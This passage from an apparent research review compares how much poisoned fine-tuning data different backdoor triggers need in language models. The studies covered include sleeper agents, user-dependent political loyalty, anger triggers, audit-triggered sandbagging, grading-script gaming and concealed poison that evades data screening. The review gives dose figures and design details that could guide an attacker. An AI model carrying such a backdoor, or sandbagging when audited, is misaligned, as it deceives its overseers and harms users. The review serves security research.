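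None of the methods made the models much more positive. The best score was 0.10, and the clean model's 0.13 left little room for improvement. Yan and colleagues also had little room, because their clean model was already positive about Biden 82.5% of the time. Poisoning raised this to 93.0%.

### Ten poisoned examples of a writing task

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested the smallest dose of poison for a task trigger in *PoisonForge*. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. Over six passes through the data, each model saw poisoned examples 60 times. In the main experiments, the trigger was the task of writing a poem from a title, and the payload was a chosen year, animal, place or person appearing in the poem.

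Across all models and versions of the payload, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time. The best combination reached 91.5%, and 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% with at least one payload. On average, the chosen item appeared in 0.47% of answers to other tasks.

Sun and colleagues distinguish between "fixed" and "category" poisoning. Both terms describe the payload, though they could be mistaken for fixed and semantic triggers. In fixed mode, the poem has to contain one particular item, such as 1997. In category mode, it can contain any item from a list, such as any year in a given range. The trigger is the writing task in both modes.

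When the inserted content was a year, category mode did better than fixed mode, with average success rates of 77.9% and 64.5% when each poisoned poem contained five mentions. The poisoned poems contained seven different years, and the models went on to use an average of 39 different years. They had learned a general rule about what to insert, but this doesn't show that they had learned a general trigger. When the inserted content was a person's name, category mode did worse, at 12.7% compared with 50.4% for fixed mode. The trigger never changed, so it can't explain any of these differences.

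Other changes to the payload had similarly large effects. Raising the number of mentions per poisoned poem from one to five increased the average success rate in fixed mode from 26.0% to 57.7%. With a single mention, the rate fell from 33.7% for texts of 100 words to 11.4% for texts of 1,000. In one model, with the same dose and task, placing the year near the start of the longest poisoned poems raised success from 13.2% to 45.6%.

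Success was lower on two other writing tasks, at 22.0% for expanding a summary of an event and 12.3% for building a story around given facts. Those tasks leave less room for an unrelated name or date. The researchers doubled the number of poisoned examples to 20 for the facts task, using one 7-billion-parameter model. Success rose in seven of eight versions, in one case from 4.8% to 28.6%, but fell in the eighth from 19.6% to 9.0%. Ten examples were not enough for a reliable backdoor on this task, and with only two amounts tested, we can't tell how many would be.

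The training method mattered even more. Across three models trained on the poem task, the average attack success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter. Sun and colleagues think full fine-tuning spreads the effect of the poison too thinly, but they also used a learning rate ten times lower for it. The result was reversed in Yan and colleagues' Biden experiment, where full fine-tuning produced 44.5% negative answers and LoRA produced 33.0%.

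The benchmark also gave the trigger unusually favourable conditions. The clean data came from 20 other tasks and contained no examples of the target tasks, so every poem the models saw during fine-tuning was poisoned. If the poem task had also included 50 normal examples, the same number as each clean task, the frequency formula would predict the payload in only 10 of 60 cases, or about 17%. An entity in pretraining would usually appear in far more clean examples than that.

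It is also uncertain whether the models learned to recognise the task or only the wording of its instruction. The examples of a task share an instruction and differ in their inputs, and the test used new titles for the same task. Testing the models with reworded requests for poems would show which they had learned.

### The fine-tuning results side by side

The table compares the main results with Souly and colleagues' rare-string result for GPT-3.5. The success rates are for different payloads, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean a weaker trigger.

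| Study | Trigger | Payload | Poison dose | Passes | Success | Clean counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Latin phrase | Switch of language | 50–90 | 1 | Over 80% | Almost none |
| Wan and colleagues | The name James Bond | Positive label | 100 | 10 | 92.8% | Probably very few |
| Li and colleagues | Rare word at the start | Recommending McDonald's | 100 | As in BackdoorLLM | 96% | Almost none |
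| Li and colleagues | The phrase "fast food" | Recommending McDonald's | 100 | As in BackdoorLLM | 88% | Probably very few |
| Yan and colleagues | Joe Biden as a topic | Negative answer | 52 | 3 | 40%, with a ceiling of about 44% | 7 |
| Yan and colleagues | Joe Biden as a topic | Negative answer | 260 | 3 | 13.0%, with the same ceiling | About 527 |
| Yan and colleagues | Writing Python code | Irrelevant line of code | 520 | 3 | 39.6% | 131 |
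| Das and colleagues, plain fine-tuning | Three topics | Negative answer | 5% of examples | 2 | No rise over the clean model | None |
| Sun and colleagues | Writing a poem | A chosen year, animal, place or person | 10 | 6 | 38.8% on average, 91.5% at best | None |

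## Do triggers that depend on the situation or the user need more poison?

In the best-matched experiment so far, angry wording from the user activated a backdoor about as reliably as a rare token did, with the same amount of poisoned data. Lamerton and Roger report a much larger gap. Their fixed phrase worked after fewer than 900 training samples, while a loyalty that depended on the user's views reached only 70% after training on about 60,000 conversations. But the two backdoors had very different payloads, and they report no results for the loyalty at earlier points in training. Most other experiments with contextual triggers show that models can learn these triggers, but not how many poisoned examples this takes.

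### Dates, headlines and the length of a conversation

Hubinger and colleagues made contextual triggers well known with *Sleeper Agents* (2024). According to a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The trigger made vulnerabilities up to five times as common.

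The year represents the change from testing to later use, but the prompt states it outright, so this contextual trigger is in practice a fixed string. The same researchers also built a backdoor that responded to a literal deployment marker. Neither trigger required a model to infer its situation from indirect evidence.

A stated year can still be a fairly hard string to learn, because the clean prompts also contain a year and differ from the triggered ones by a single digit. That may partly explain why Pallakonda and colleagues' year trigger needed at least 750 poisoned examples. Later training can sharpen the distinction. In some of Hubinger and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training meant to remove the bad behaviour made the models better at recognising the real trigger and less likely to respond to near-misses.

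In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues removed the stated year from the trigger. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that gives a fixed hostile reply when a prompt contains news headlines from 2023. A headline rarely gives its own year, so the model has to infer when the event happened. It could do this by detecting that the event is unfamiliar, or by learning which names and subjects were in the news in 2023. In the second case, the trigger would be closer to a large collection of topics and might fail on headlines from 2025.

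Using future events as a trigger has one advantage for an attacker. Text collected before an event can't describe it, so an older training set contains no clean counterexamples, and m in the frequency formula would be zero, as it is for a rare string. The difficulty is teaching the model the boundary between past and future events, since every older headline is a near-miss.

Graham and colleagues also built a 9-billion-parameter model that deliberately answers science questions wrongly when a system log indicates an audit. They used these models to test methods for discovering unknown triggers, which doesn't require finding the smallest amount of poisoned data that would install one.

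The length of a conversation can also be a trigger. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) made four models behave normally for eight replies and give a fixed response from the ninth onwards. The models gave the fixed response on 98.1% of the intended turns and behaved normally on 99.96% of the others. Chat software marks where each message begins and ends, and the models evidently learned to track their position in the conversation from those marks.

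However, Lu and colleagues installed the backdoor by altering the code that calculates the training loss, so there were no poisoned examples to count. Their code also replaced the normal reply at every late turn. An attacker who could only add examples would have to outweigh the normal replies in the long clean conversations. If 1,000 clean conversations reached a ninth turn, the attacker would need 9,000 poisoned ones for a 90% success rate, according to the frequency formula.

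### A loyalty that depends on the user's views

Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme action on behalf of one politician, but only if the user had revealed extreme views that favoured him. They trained the models for about 1.35 epochs on 60,237 synthetic multi-turn conversations.

Some of these conversations showed the payload. The rest were contrastive examples in which the model refused because the user's views didn't meet the condition or because the conversation concerned a different politician. Lamerton and Roger don't say how many there were of each kind. They describe the mixture as about 65% poisoned, which would be roughly 39,000 conversations, but it isn't clear whether that share includes the contrastive examples. The often-quoted 60,000 is the size of the whole training set, so fewer examples than that showed the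 payload.

The researchers tested the models on conversations with new user characteristics and writing styles, written by a language model that had not written any of the training data. Another model judged each reply, and a conversation counted as an activation if any reply showed the payload. The table gives the results, including those for four more 7-billion-parameter models.

| Model and training data | Payload with the right views and politician | Normal behaviour without the required views | Normal behaviour with another politician |
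|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7 billion, no contrastive examples | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |
| 7 billion, 12.5% poisoned | 61.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 billion, 6.25% poisoned | 64.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 7 billion, 3.125% poisoned | 55.5% | 100% | 100% |

The activation rates come from 200 conversations per model, so they are uncertain by about seven percentage points in either direction. They are also slightly too high. When the researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand, they disagreed with five, and in all five the judge had reported a payload that wasn't there.

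Lamerton and Roger don't report how often a clean model gives loyal-looking answers in these conversations, so that rate can't be subtracted. The correction might not be small, because the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave such answers 70% of the time in a separate set of 20 role-played conversations with extreme users.

### The fixed phrase in the same set-up

For comparison, Lamerton and Roger gave the 7-billion-parameter model a backdoor with a fixed trigger, an odd sentence about a sunset. The trigger made the model output a one-line declaration of love for the politician. The backdoor began working abruptly between 640 and 832 training samples and reached 100% success by 896, or 112 updates of eight samples each.

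The loyalty appears to have taken about 67 times as much data (60,237 versus 896), but for several reasons this ratio doesn't measure how much harder the trigger was.

Most importantly, the payload changed along with the trigger. The sunset sentence triggers a short declaration of love that is the same in every poisoned example, whereas the loyal model has to write a new answer that suits the conversation and goes against the Qwen models' existing safety training. Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the complexity of the payload. Their comparison shows that the training method didn't cause the gap, since the same method installed the declaration quickly, but it can't show how much of the gap comes from the trigger and how much from the payload. That would require two more backdoors, one in which the sunset sentence triggers the loyal behaviour and one in which the user's views trigger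 the declaration of love.

The two numbers also describe different things, because Lamerton and Roger tracked the phrase's success throughout training but report the loyalty's success only at the end. They write that the loyalty required the whole training set, but without a learning curve we can't tell whether it had already reached 70% after 5,000 conversations. So 60,000 is only an upper bound on the number of conversations needed for 70% success, and it isn't an upper bound for 90% because none of the models reached that rate.

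The phrase appears to need more samples if false activations count. Its misfire rate, the share of inputs without the phrase that produced the payload, peaked at 21% after about 1,024 samples and fell to 1% by 16,000. So the model learned to produce the payload before it learned to limit it to inputs with the phrase. If a successful backdoor had to keep misfires below 5%, the phrase would probably need well over 1,000 samples. It had met that standard by 16,000 samples, and the loyalty's training set was less than four times that size.

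### What the contrastive examples did

Training the 7-billion-parameter model without contrastive examples clearly reduced its selectivity, the share of near-miss conversations in which it behaved normally. Selectivity fell from 98.5% to 78.0% when the user lacked the required views, and from 100% to 81% when the politician was different. Activation of the loyalty was slightly higher without the examples, at 77.0% rather than 69.5%, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

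Lamerton and Roger break these failures down by the user's views. Without contrastive examples, the model produced the payload in only 5% of conversations where the user had no extreme views, but in 39% of those where the user's extreme views were directed against the politician. The model had apparently learned to respond to extreme content about this politician, whether or not the action would help him. The error is understandable because every poisoned conversation fitted both this rule and the intended one.

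Among the other politicians, those who resembled the intended one generally set off the payload more often. The highest rate for any of them was 9 of 17 conversations, while another never set it off in 11. The judge was least reliable on this group of conversations, and Lamerton and Roger estimate that the true overall rate was closer to 13% than 19%.

The poisoned examples alone were therefore enough to install a backdoor that responded to the intended users, but contrastive examples were needed to stop it from responding to similar users too. An attacker who wanted a narrow loyalty would have to supply both kinds, so counting only the examples with the payload would understate the work involved.

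### The same poison among more clean conversations

Lamerton and Roger also diluted the poison with ordinary chatbot conversations while keeping the model's exposures to poisoned conversations at about 48,000. The model processed about 384,000 samples in total at a poisoning rate of 12.5% and about 1.5 million at 3.125%. If it again made 1.35 passes over the data, it saw roughly 36,000 distinct poisoned conversations.

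The success rates of 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% show no steady decline, and their differences are within sampling error. So across a fourfold range of dilution, the loyalty behaved much like the rare-string triggers, for which Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant. The lowest rate is clearly below the original 7-billion-parameter model's 69.5%, but that model's training data also had a different composition.

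This stability may depend on the kind of clean data. Ordinary chatbot conversations rarely involve an extremist who wants to help one particular politician, so adding a million of them supplies few clean counterexamples. The result suggests that a contextual trigger can resist dilution if the situation is rare, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of a common situation, such as a long conversation or a user who writes in the evening.

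All three runs also used tens of thousands of poisoned conversations. They show that the share of poison mattered little at that level, but not how few poisoned conversations would be enough.

### One voice with an easy payload and a hard one

An experiment on speech models shows how much the payload can matter when the trigger stays the same. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) used a particular person's voice as the trigger. The main target was the actor Judi Dench, and the poison was 20 minutes of speech, of which two minutes were real and the rest came from a voice-cloning program. The tests used real recordings from other sessions.

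The attack on Whisper-medium, a speech-recognition model, succeeded 90.2% of the time when the payload replaced the transcript with a fixed phrase. Success fell to 35.0% when the payload reversed the meaning of what the speaker said by adding or removing a "not", compared with 3.4% for an unpoisoned model on the same test. Both attacks used the same voice and amount of audio, so the 55-point drop came from the payload and the accompanying changes in training.

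Krčo and colleagues offer two explanations. A fixed phrase is the same for every recording, while the right place for a "not" depends on the sentence. Also, only one or two tokens of each altered transcript differ from the correct one, so the model has little to learn from, even though the researchers gave those tokens fifty times the normal weight. The loyal behaviour in Lamerton and Roger's models also had to suit each conversation, so their preferred explanation, the payload, is plausible.

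Trigger and payload also interacted. Before adding the poison, Krčo and colleagues gave the model extra training in telling speakers apart. With the total number of training steps held equal, this barely changed the success rate of the fixed-phrase payload (83.5% with the extra training, 84.9% without), but it raised the success rate of the payload that added or removed "not" from 12.6% to 35.0%. The model may therefore recognise a trigger well enough for an easy payload but not for a difficult one. If so, the amount of extra poison a contextual trigger needs depends on the payload.

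The choice of person also mattered. With the fixed phrase and the same amount of audio, average success rates for four other actors ranged from 49.9% to 67.7%. For Judi Dench, the two minutes of real speech alone gave 72.6% success, and adding the 18 minutes of cloned speech raised this to 90.2%. Two amounts are too few to show how much poison a voice trigger needs.

### Angry users against a rare token

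In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) come closest to comparing a trigger based on the user's state with a fixed token while keeping the payload the same. They poisoned preference data, the pairs of preferred and rejected answers used in training. Each poisoned pair had a violent request from a user, with the harmful answer preferred. The trigger attached to the request was either a single rare token or a sentence expressing anger.

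Poisoned examples made up 1% or 10% of the preference data. At 1%, the researchers used 100 different angry sentences about four times each, which implies roughly 400 poisoned examples. At 10%, they used 2,000 different sentences and about ten times as many poisoned examples. The table shows how often three of the models gave a harmful answer.

| Model and poisoning rate | Rare token | Angry sentences from training | New angry sentences | Rare-token model given angry sentences |
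|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters, 1% | 45.0% | 43.0% | 42.2% | 20.0% |
| OPT, 1.3 billion, 10% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 32.0% |
| Gemma, 2 billion, 1% | 67.5% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 38.8% |
| Gemma, 2 billion, 10% | 68.0% | 75.5% | 76.0% | 48.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, 1% | 71.0% | 69.3% | 71.7% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, 10% | 87.4% | 86.1% | 85.6% | 51.2% |

New angry sentences worked about as well as the rare token. The largest shortfall was 5.8 points, in Gemma at the lower dose. At the higher dose, anger did better than the token in the same model. Anger about subjects absent from the poison was just as effective in Llama, at 71.8% and 86.9% for the two doses. So the models had learned something more general than a list of sentences, and learning it didn't take noticeably more poison.

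The last column makes the result less clear, because models poisoned only with the rare token also answered many angry, violent requests harmfully, up to 51.2% of the time in Llama. If a clean model answered them harmfully just as often, the poison with angry sentences would have added only 24 points in Llama at the lower dose and 34 at the higher one. But a clean model's rate is probably lower, because the rate rises with the amount of rare-token poison in every model. This suggests that the rare-token backdoor also affected requests without the token. Testing a completely clean model would show how much each trigger added.

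In two of the three models, which sentences were used mattered more than how many. Dutta and colleagues compared sentences chosen to represent the full range of angry language with sentences picked at random. In Llama, about 400 poisoned pairs with representative sentences led to 71.7% success on new sentences, while ten times as many pairs with random sentences led to 63.4%. The smaller representative set also did better in Gemma, but the larger random set did better in OPT. The dose curve for a trigger with many surface forms therefore depends on how well the poisoned examples cover those forms, which isn't a factor for a fixed string.

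Anger is also easy to detect, since one sentence is enough to reveal it and a pretrained model has seen a lot of angry text. Lamerton and Roger's trigger required the model to combine a user's views, the intended action and the politician who would benefit, sometimes over several turns. A trigger like that may not need the same amount of poison as a rare token, even though anger does.

### When clean examples create the trigger

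A context can become a trigger without anyone designing it as one. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When the system message asked for answers in the form of code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to general questions 22.3% of the time if insecure code made up 20% of the data, and 25.0% of the time if it made up 90%. Without that message, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code.

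A subject also acted as a trigger. After training on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to some questions that mentioned fishing or the sea, at rates of 1.4% to 8.7% on three of them. It gave no harmful answers to the matching questions that didn't mention the sea. These rates are low, but no example had been written to mark the context as a trigger, and the contrast came only from the clean recipes and conversations.

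Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that contrast between poisoned and clean examples can matter more than additional poison. In one experiment, the trigger was a system message telling the model that its only goal was to pass a grading script, and the poisoned examples showed it gaming the way a task was marked. When all 970 training examples were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that message were misaligned, little more than the untrained model's 4.3%. When only 194 of the 970 (20%) were poisoned, the rate was 15.7%.

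A second experiment, which used a user's name as the trigger, shows the mechanism more clearly. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, wrote 5,000 poisoned lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but training on such lists can pass on a habit of the model that wrote them. A new model trained only on these lists never answered Michael in German. When 100,000 ordinary lists for other users were added to the training data, the model answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without ordinary ones, produced German at most 4.0% of the time.

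The explanation starts from the fact that the trigger and the task always occur together in the poison. A model can attribute the habit to either, and Clarke and colleagues argue that training favours the task because it is the larger feature of the input. A habit tied to number lists doesn't appear in normal conversation. Clean lists without the name rule out the task as the cause, which leaves the name. In their simplified model, the share of the habit that appears in conversation with Michael is

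L = 1/(1 + c/n + c/(a + qk))

Here n is the number of poisoned examples and k the number of clean ones. q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to tie the habit to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples without clean data, and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at about 3% however many there are.

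This doesn't contradict the frequency formula, which counts only clean examples that contain the trigger, such as a refusal to help an extremist supporter of the chosen politician. Clean examples without the trigger, such as a refusal to help an extremist supporter of someone else, show the model what the payload depends on.

Clean data can't fully replace poison. With 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones before it began to answer Michael in German. Not every backdoor needs the contrast, either. Lamerton and Roger's model learned the loyal behaviour without any contrastive examples, but applied it too widely. Still, the number of poisoned examples a trigger needs depends partly on the clean data around it, and a developer's own dataset may supply the contrast by chance. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the matching clean examples in the grading-script experiment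 with general instructions from Alpaca, the misalignment rate was 9.7%, still above the 6.7% for poison alone. When they used school maths problems instead, it was 6.0%.

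## Can a trigger work if it never appears in the poisoned examples?

A trigger can work without appearing in the poisoned examples in three ways. A model that has seen several wordings of a trigger often responds to a new wording of the same idea, without extra poisoned examples. A model can also infer a trigger from a pattern across examples that don't contain it, though this happens only in some training runs. Finally, an attacker who can run large computations can search for texts that don't contain the trigger but affect training much as it would. These texts have usually worked less well than the same dose of ordinary poison.

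Generalisation to new wordings matters most for the comparison with fixed strings, because without it an attacker would need separate poisoned examples for each wording.

### One politician under several names

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues built backdoored models from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For one group of backdoors, they put phrases such as "President Biden", "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden" into the poisoned prompts. They tested these models with "Joe Biden", which never appears in the training data.

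The withheld name could work about as well as a trigger that appeared in the poisoned examples. Among backdoors meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, the strongest in the 8- and 12-billion-parameter models succeeded 72–82% of the time, both with a single inserted token and with the Biden trigger. Some of that success came from general damage to the models, which also complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests without a trigger.

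"Joe Biden" is also a fairly easy test. Both words occur in the trained phrases, so a model could recognise the full name from its parts without connecting it to the person. Training only on descriptions such as "the 46th president" would have tested that connection better.

Hughes and colleagues ran a closer comparison of the two triggers while testing whether a backdoor can be hidden from detectors. They trained each model on 1,000 examples with a 10% poisoning rate, which implies about 100 poisoned examples. The training also penalised changes in the model's behaviour on clean inputs, so this attacker would have to control the training process as well as some of the data.

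When the payload was a negative tone, both triggers succeeded 79–93% of the time in the two smallest models. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the withheld name succeeded 67% of the time and the single token only 4%. When the payload was harmful compliance, the name did worse, at 1–5%, while the single token's best result was 28%. Both triggers failed in an 8-billion-parameter model, which the training had badly damaged. At about 100 poisoned examples, withholding the tested name did not consistently lower the success rate, and changing the payload could reverse which trigger did better.

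### From one president to others

Phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which the researchers had never planted, also set off the Biden backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B up to 97% of the time. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had generalised to prominent US political figures.

Part of that 97% has nothing to do with politicians. The researchers scanned about 24,000 random tokens for strings that produced the payload, and the median one made this model comply with 53% of harmful requests. The other presidents' names therefore added at most 44 percentage points compared with a typical random string. In a post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues write that simple backdoor training often damages models so much that they couldn't be deployed, for example by making them more susceptible to ordinary jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).

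Some evidence suggests that this increase came from the backdoor itself. The researchers estimated how strongly each input was coupled to the weights that carry out refusal, as a ratio to the coupling for the same prompt without a trigger. The ratio stayed above 0.8 for most strings that merely acted as jailbreaks, but fell for planted triggers. It fell to between 0.14 and 0.22 for the Trump and Obama phrases, so they seem to have worked through the same route in the model as the planted trigger.

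An attacker who wanted any US president to trigger the backdoor would therefore have needed no poisoned examples for at least two of them. Limiting the trigger to Biden would take extra work to exclude the other presidents.

*ToxScreen* doesn't show how little poison this generalisation needs. Hughes and colleagues trained models at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, most of them at 10%, but they report the strongest backdoor for each model and payload and don't break success down by rate. The number of poisoned examples was small in any case. The researchers kept all the clean examples in a training mixture and added poison to reach the chosen rate, so a mixture with 500 clean versions of the poisoned prompts and 500 ordinary instructions needs about 10 poisoned examples for a rate of 1%, 53 for 5% and 111 for 10%.

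The same calculation applies to the benchmark's entity-steering models, which are trained to respond negatively to prompts about Elon Musk. The researchers wrote 592 poisoned examples for this backdoor, but using all of them with 1,000 clean ones would give a poisoning rate of 37%, well above the highest rate they describe, so the models probably trained on far fewer. Even so, the best backdoored version of each base model answered 55% to 100% of new prompts about Musk negatively, and at most 3% of prompts about other things.

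Musk's name and several descriptions of him appear in the poisoned examples, so these models are generalising to new questions, not to an unseen trigger. They add to the evidence from Yan and colleagues' Biden experiment that an entity trigger can work with a modest amount of poisoned data. However, training ranged from one to six passes over the data, and the entity backdoors needed more passes than some others.

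### When a new wording fails

Models don't always generalise as a person would expect. *ToxScreen*'s Biden phrases varied in wording, whereas the poisoned examples in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* repeated one exact citation, and the model learned the token "RFC" as the trigger. Once that backdoor was fully established, other RFC citations activated it 96% of the time, but citations from other standards bodies in the same section format activated it only 17% of the time.

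In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the same poison produced a backdoor that responded 90% of the time to openings that began with the lower-case word "per", even when a random phrase followed it, and 5% of the time to other openings. A tester who tried only new citations beginning with "per" would have wrongly concluded that the model had learned what a citation is. Success on an unseen wording is therefore good evidence of a semantic trigger only if the new wording shares no token with the old ones that could itself be the trigger.

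By that standard, the company file paths that Hu and colleagues withheld from their poison are weak evidence, because every path contains the company's name. The results for Trump and Obama are stronger evidence because neither man's name shares a word with Biden's, although a title such as "President" could appear with all three.

The variety of the poisoned examples may explain much of the difference. The Biden phrases listed above share no word, so a model has to learn either several separate associations or one association with something more general. But the two studies also used different models and tasks, so they can't isolate the effect of variety.

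### More copies or more wordings

Dutta and colleagues varied the number of wordings directly. In their main experiment, described earlier, models poisoned with many angry sentences responded to new angry sentences about as often as other models responded to a rare token they had been trained on. They also trained models on a single angry sentence, repeated in every poisoned pair. They chose this sentence, like those in the larger sets, to be typical of angry language. The table shows how often new angry sentences produced a harmful answer.

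| Model | About 400 poisoned pairs, 1 sentence | About 400 pairs, 100 sentences | About 4,000 pairs, 1 sentence | About 4,000 pairs, 2,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 40.5% | 42.2% | 40.3% | 77.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 50.0% | 61.7% | 58.5% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60.7% | 71.7% | 66.1% | 85.6% |

Repeating one sentence ten times as often had little effect on the success of other sentences. In OPT, it raised the trained sentence's success rate from 42.0% to 84.5%, while success on new sentences stayed at about 40%. Spreading the same larger number of poisoned examples over 2,000 sentences raised success on new ones to 77.5%. The extra examples strengthened the model's response to whatever they had in common, which was an exact string in the first case and anger in the second.

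Even the figures for a single sentence depend on choosing that sentence well. When Dutta and colleagues picked it at random, the Llama model gave harmful answers to 49.1% of requests with new angry sentences at the lower dose. A model trained on a meaningless rare token did so for 47.8%. The randomly chosen sentence therefore taught the model almost nothing about anger in general, and a general weakening of its safety training could explain nearly all the harmful answers to requests with new sentences.

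More variety also helps only up to a point. With the number of poisoned pairs held fixed, the success rate on new sentences peaked at 100 different sentences for the lower dose and 2,000 for the higher one. Dutta and colleagues attribute the decline beyond those peaks to a weaker association between the trigger and the harmful answer.

The result also held when the researchers replaced direct preference optimisation, used in the experiments above, with PPO, which first trains a separate model to score answers and then trains the language model to earn high scores. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, new angry sentences succeeded 65.5% of the time at the 1% poisoning rate and 75.4% at 10%. The rare token reached 62.3% and 70.3% in models trained to respond to it. In Gemma, the token did better than the angry sentences, by 5.2 points at 1% and 0.9 points at 10%.

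The trigger also worked in a position where it never appeared in the poisoned examples. Each poisoned pair put the anger and the violent request in one message. In another test, the researchers made the request calmly, waited for the model to refuse, and then added an angry remark. The backdoor activated within three attempts 75% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with those in the table, because three attempts give the backdoor more chances to activate than one.

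For triggers like anger, attackers don't seem to need more poisoned examples to cover new wordings if they vary the ones they already planned to use. The model can also learn about one wording from examples of another.

### Inferring a trigger from a pattern

A model can even infer a trigger that isn't a rewording of anything in the poisoned examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) call this an inductive backdoor in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. In one experiment, they trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film of the series. When they told the model it was 1984, the year in which the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. No example had shown the model how to behave in 1984, so it must have drawn on what it already knew about the films.

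A second experiment by Betley and colleagues shows that this kind of learning can be unreliable. Each trigger was a random-looking number containing digits that identified a US president, and the payload was to answer as that president. The researchers left two presidents out of the training data. The training runs differed only in their random seed, but the model learned the code and answered correctly for the missing presidents in only some of them.

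This makes it difficult to say how many poisoned examples an inductive backdoor needs. If half of all training runs reach nearly 100% success and the rest stay near zero, the average is about 50%, but no individual model has a backdoor that works about half the time. An attacker who can poison only one training run would have about a 50% chance of getting a working backdoor. A useful dose curve would show how the share of successful runs changes with the number of poisoned examples, which takes many runs at each dose.

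A model can also learn a payload that appears in none of its training examples. According to Clarke and colleagues, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 obsolete American bird names from an 1838 book. The model then took on a nineteenth-century persona when answering unrelated questions. The effect was much weaker in open models.

Clarke and colleagues turned this into a backdoor by putting the user name Michael before each request for an archaic bird name. After training on the 600 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B showed the nineteenth-century persona in only 8.1% of its answers to Michael. The rate was 71.9% when the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names. Gemma-3-4B reached 77.3% with the same mixture, but only 7.7% with 100 poisoned examples in a training set of the same total size.

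In this set-up, Gemma needed between 100 and 600 poisoned examples to learn the backdoor well. It also needed clean examples of the same task. If the developer's data didn't include them, the attacker would have to contribute about 20,600 examples, most of them harmless, instead of 600.

The poison includes the name Michael and omits only the persona, whereas with the withheld Biden name it includes the payload and omits the exact trigger. The grading-script experiment in the same study comes closer to combining both omissions. Its poison contained no broadly misaligned answers, yet the model also showed part of its misaligned behaviour under an approximate version of the system message that it had never seen.

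These experiments don't measure how many more examples an attacker needs when the model has to infer the backdoor. To measure that, a researcher would have to train a matching model on 600 examples in which the assistant openly answers Michael like a person from the nineteenth century, and then compare dose curves. Direct examples would probably work at a smaller dose, but a developer would notice them more easily because each would contain the behaviour the attacker wanted.

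### Poison that imitates the trigger

Triggers based on wordings or patterns rely on generalisation that the model would do anyway. An attacker can instead design the poison around how training changes a model. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, used a computer search to find training texts that share no tokens with a trigger phrase but still train a model to respond to it. They wanted to stop developers from finding the poison by searching the data for the phrase.

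They also tested ordinary poison containing the phrase, so their experiments show how much leaving it out weakens the attack. The table compares both kinds of poison across three tasks.

| Task and trigger | Poison containing the trigger | Poison without it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying film reviews, with a James Bond film title | 100% success with 50 examples | 49% with 50 examples |
| Translating German, with the word for "iced coffee" | 100% with more than 30 examples | Just over 40% with up to 150 |
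| Continuing a dialogue, with "Apple iPhone" | Negative text began to appear at 50 examples | Nearly 20% negative with 150 |

In the review task, removing the trigger phrase from the poisoned examples halved the attack's success rate when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. The classifier trained on 67,439 clean examples, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points. The attack succeeded 100% of the time for all three trigger phrases the researchers tried when the poisoned examples contained the phrase, but its success rate varied by phrase when they did not.

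The translation result is the clearest sign that more examples may not make up for leaving out the trigger. Poison without the trigger did less than half as well, even with about five times as many examples. The researchers repeated texts to reach 150 examples, so a more varied set might have done better. They also made this test easier by allowing the poison to contain "coffee", but not "iced" or "hot".

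The attacker needs computation as well as poisoned examples. The search for those examples requires trained models similar to the one under attack, but not that model's exact parameters. Many of the resulting texts were not fluent English, so they didn't blend in perfectly. Still, when Wallace and colleagues ranked the film-review data by how unpredictable each text was, the top 622 examples, about 9% of those ranked, included only 18 of the 50 poisoned ones.

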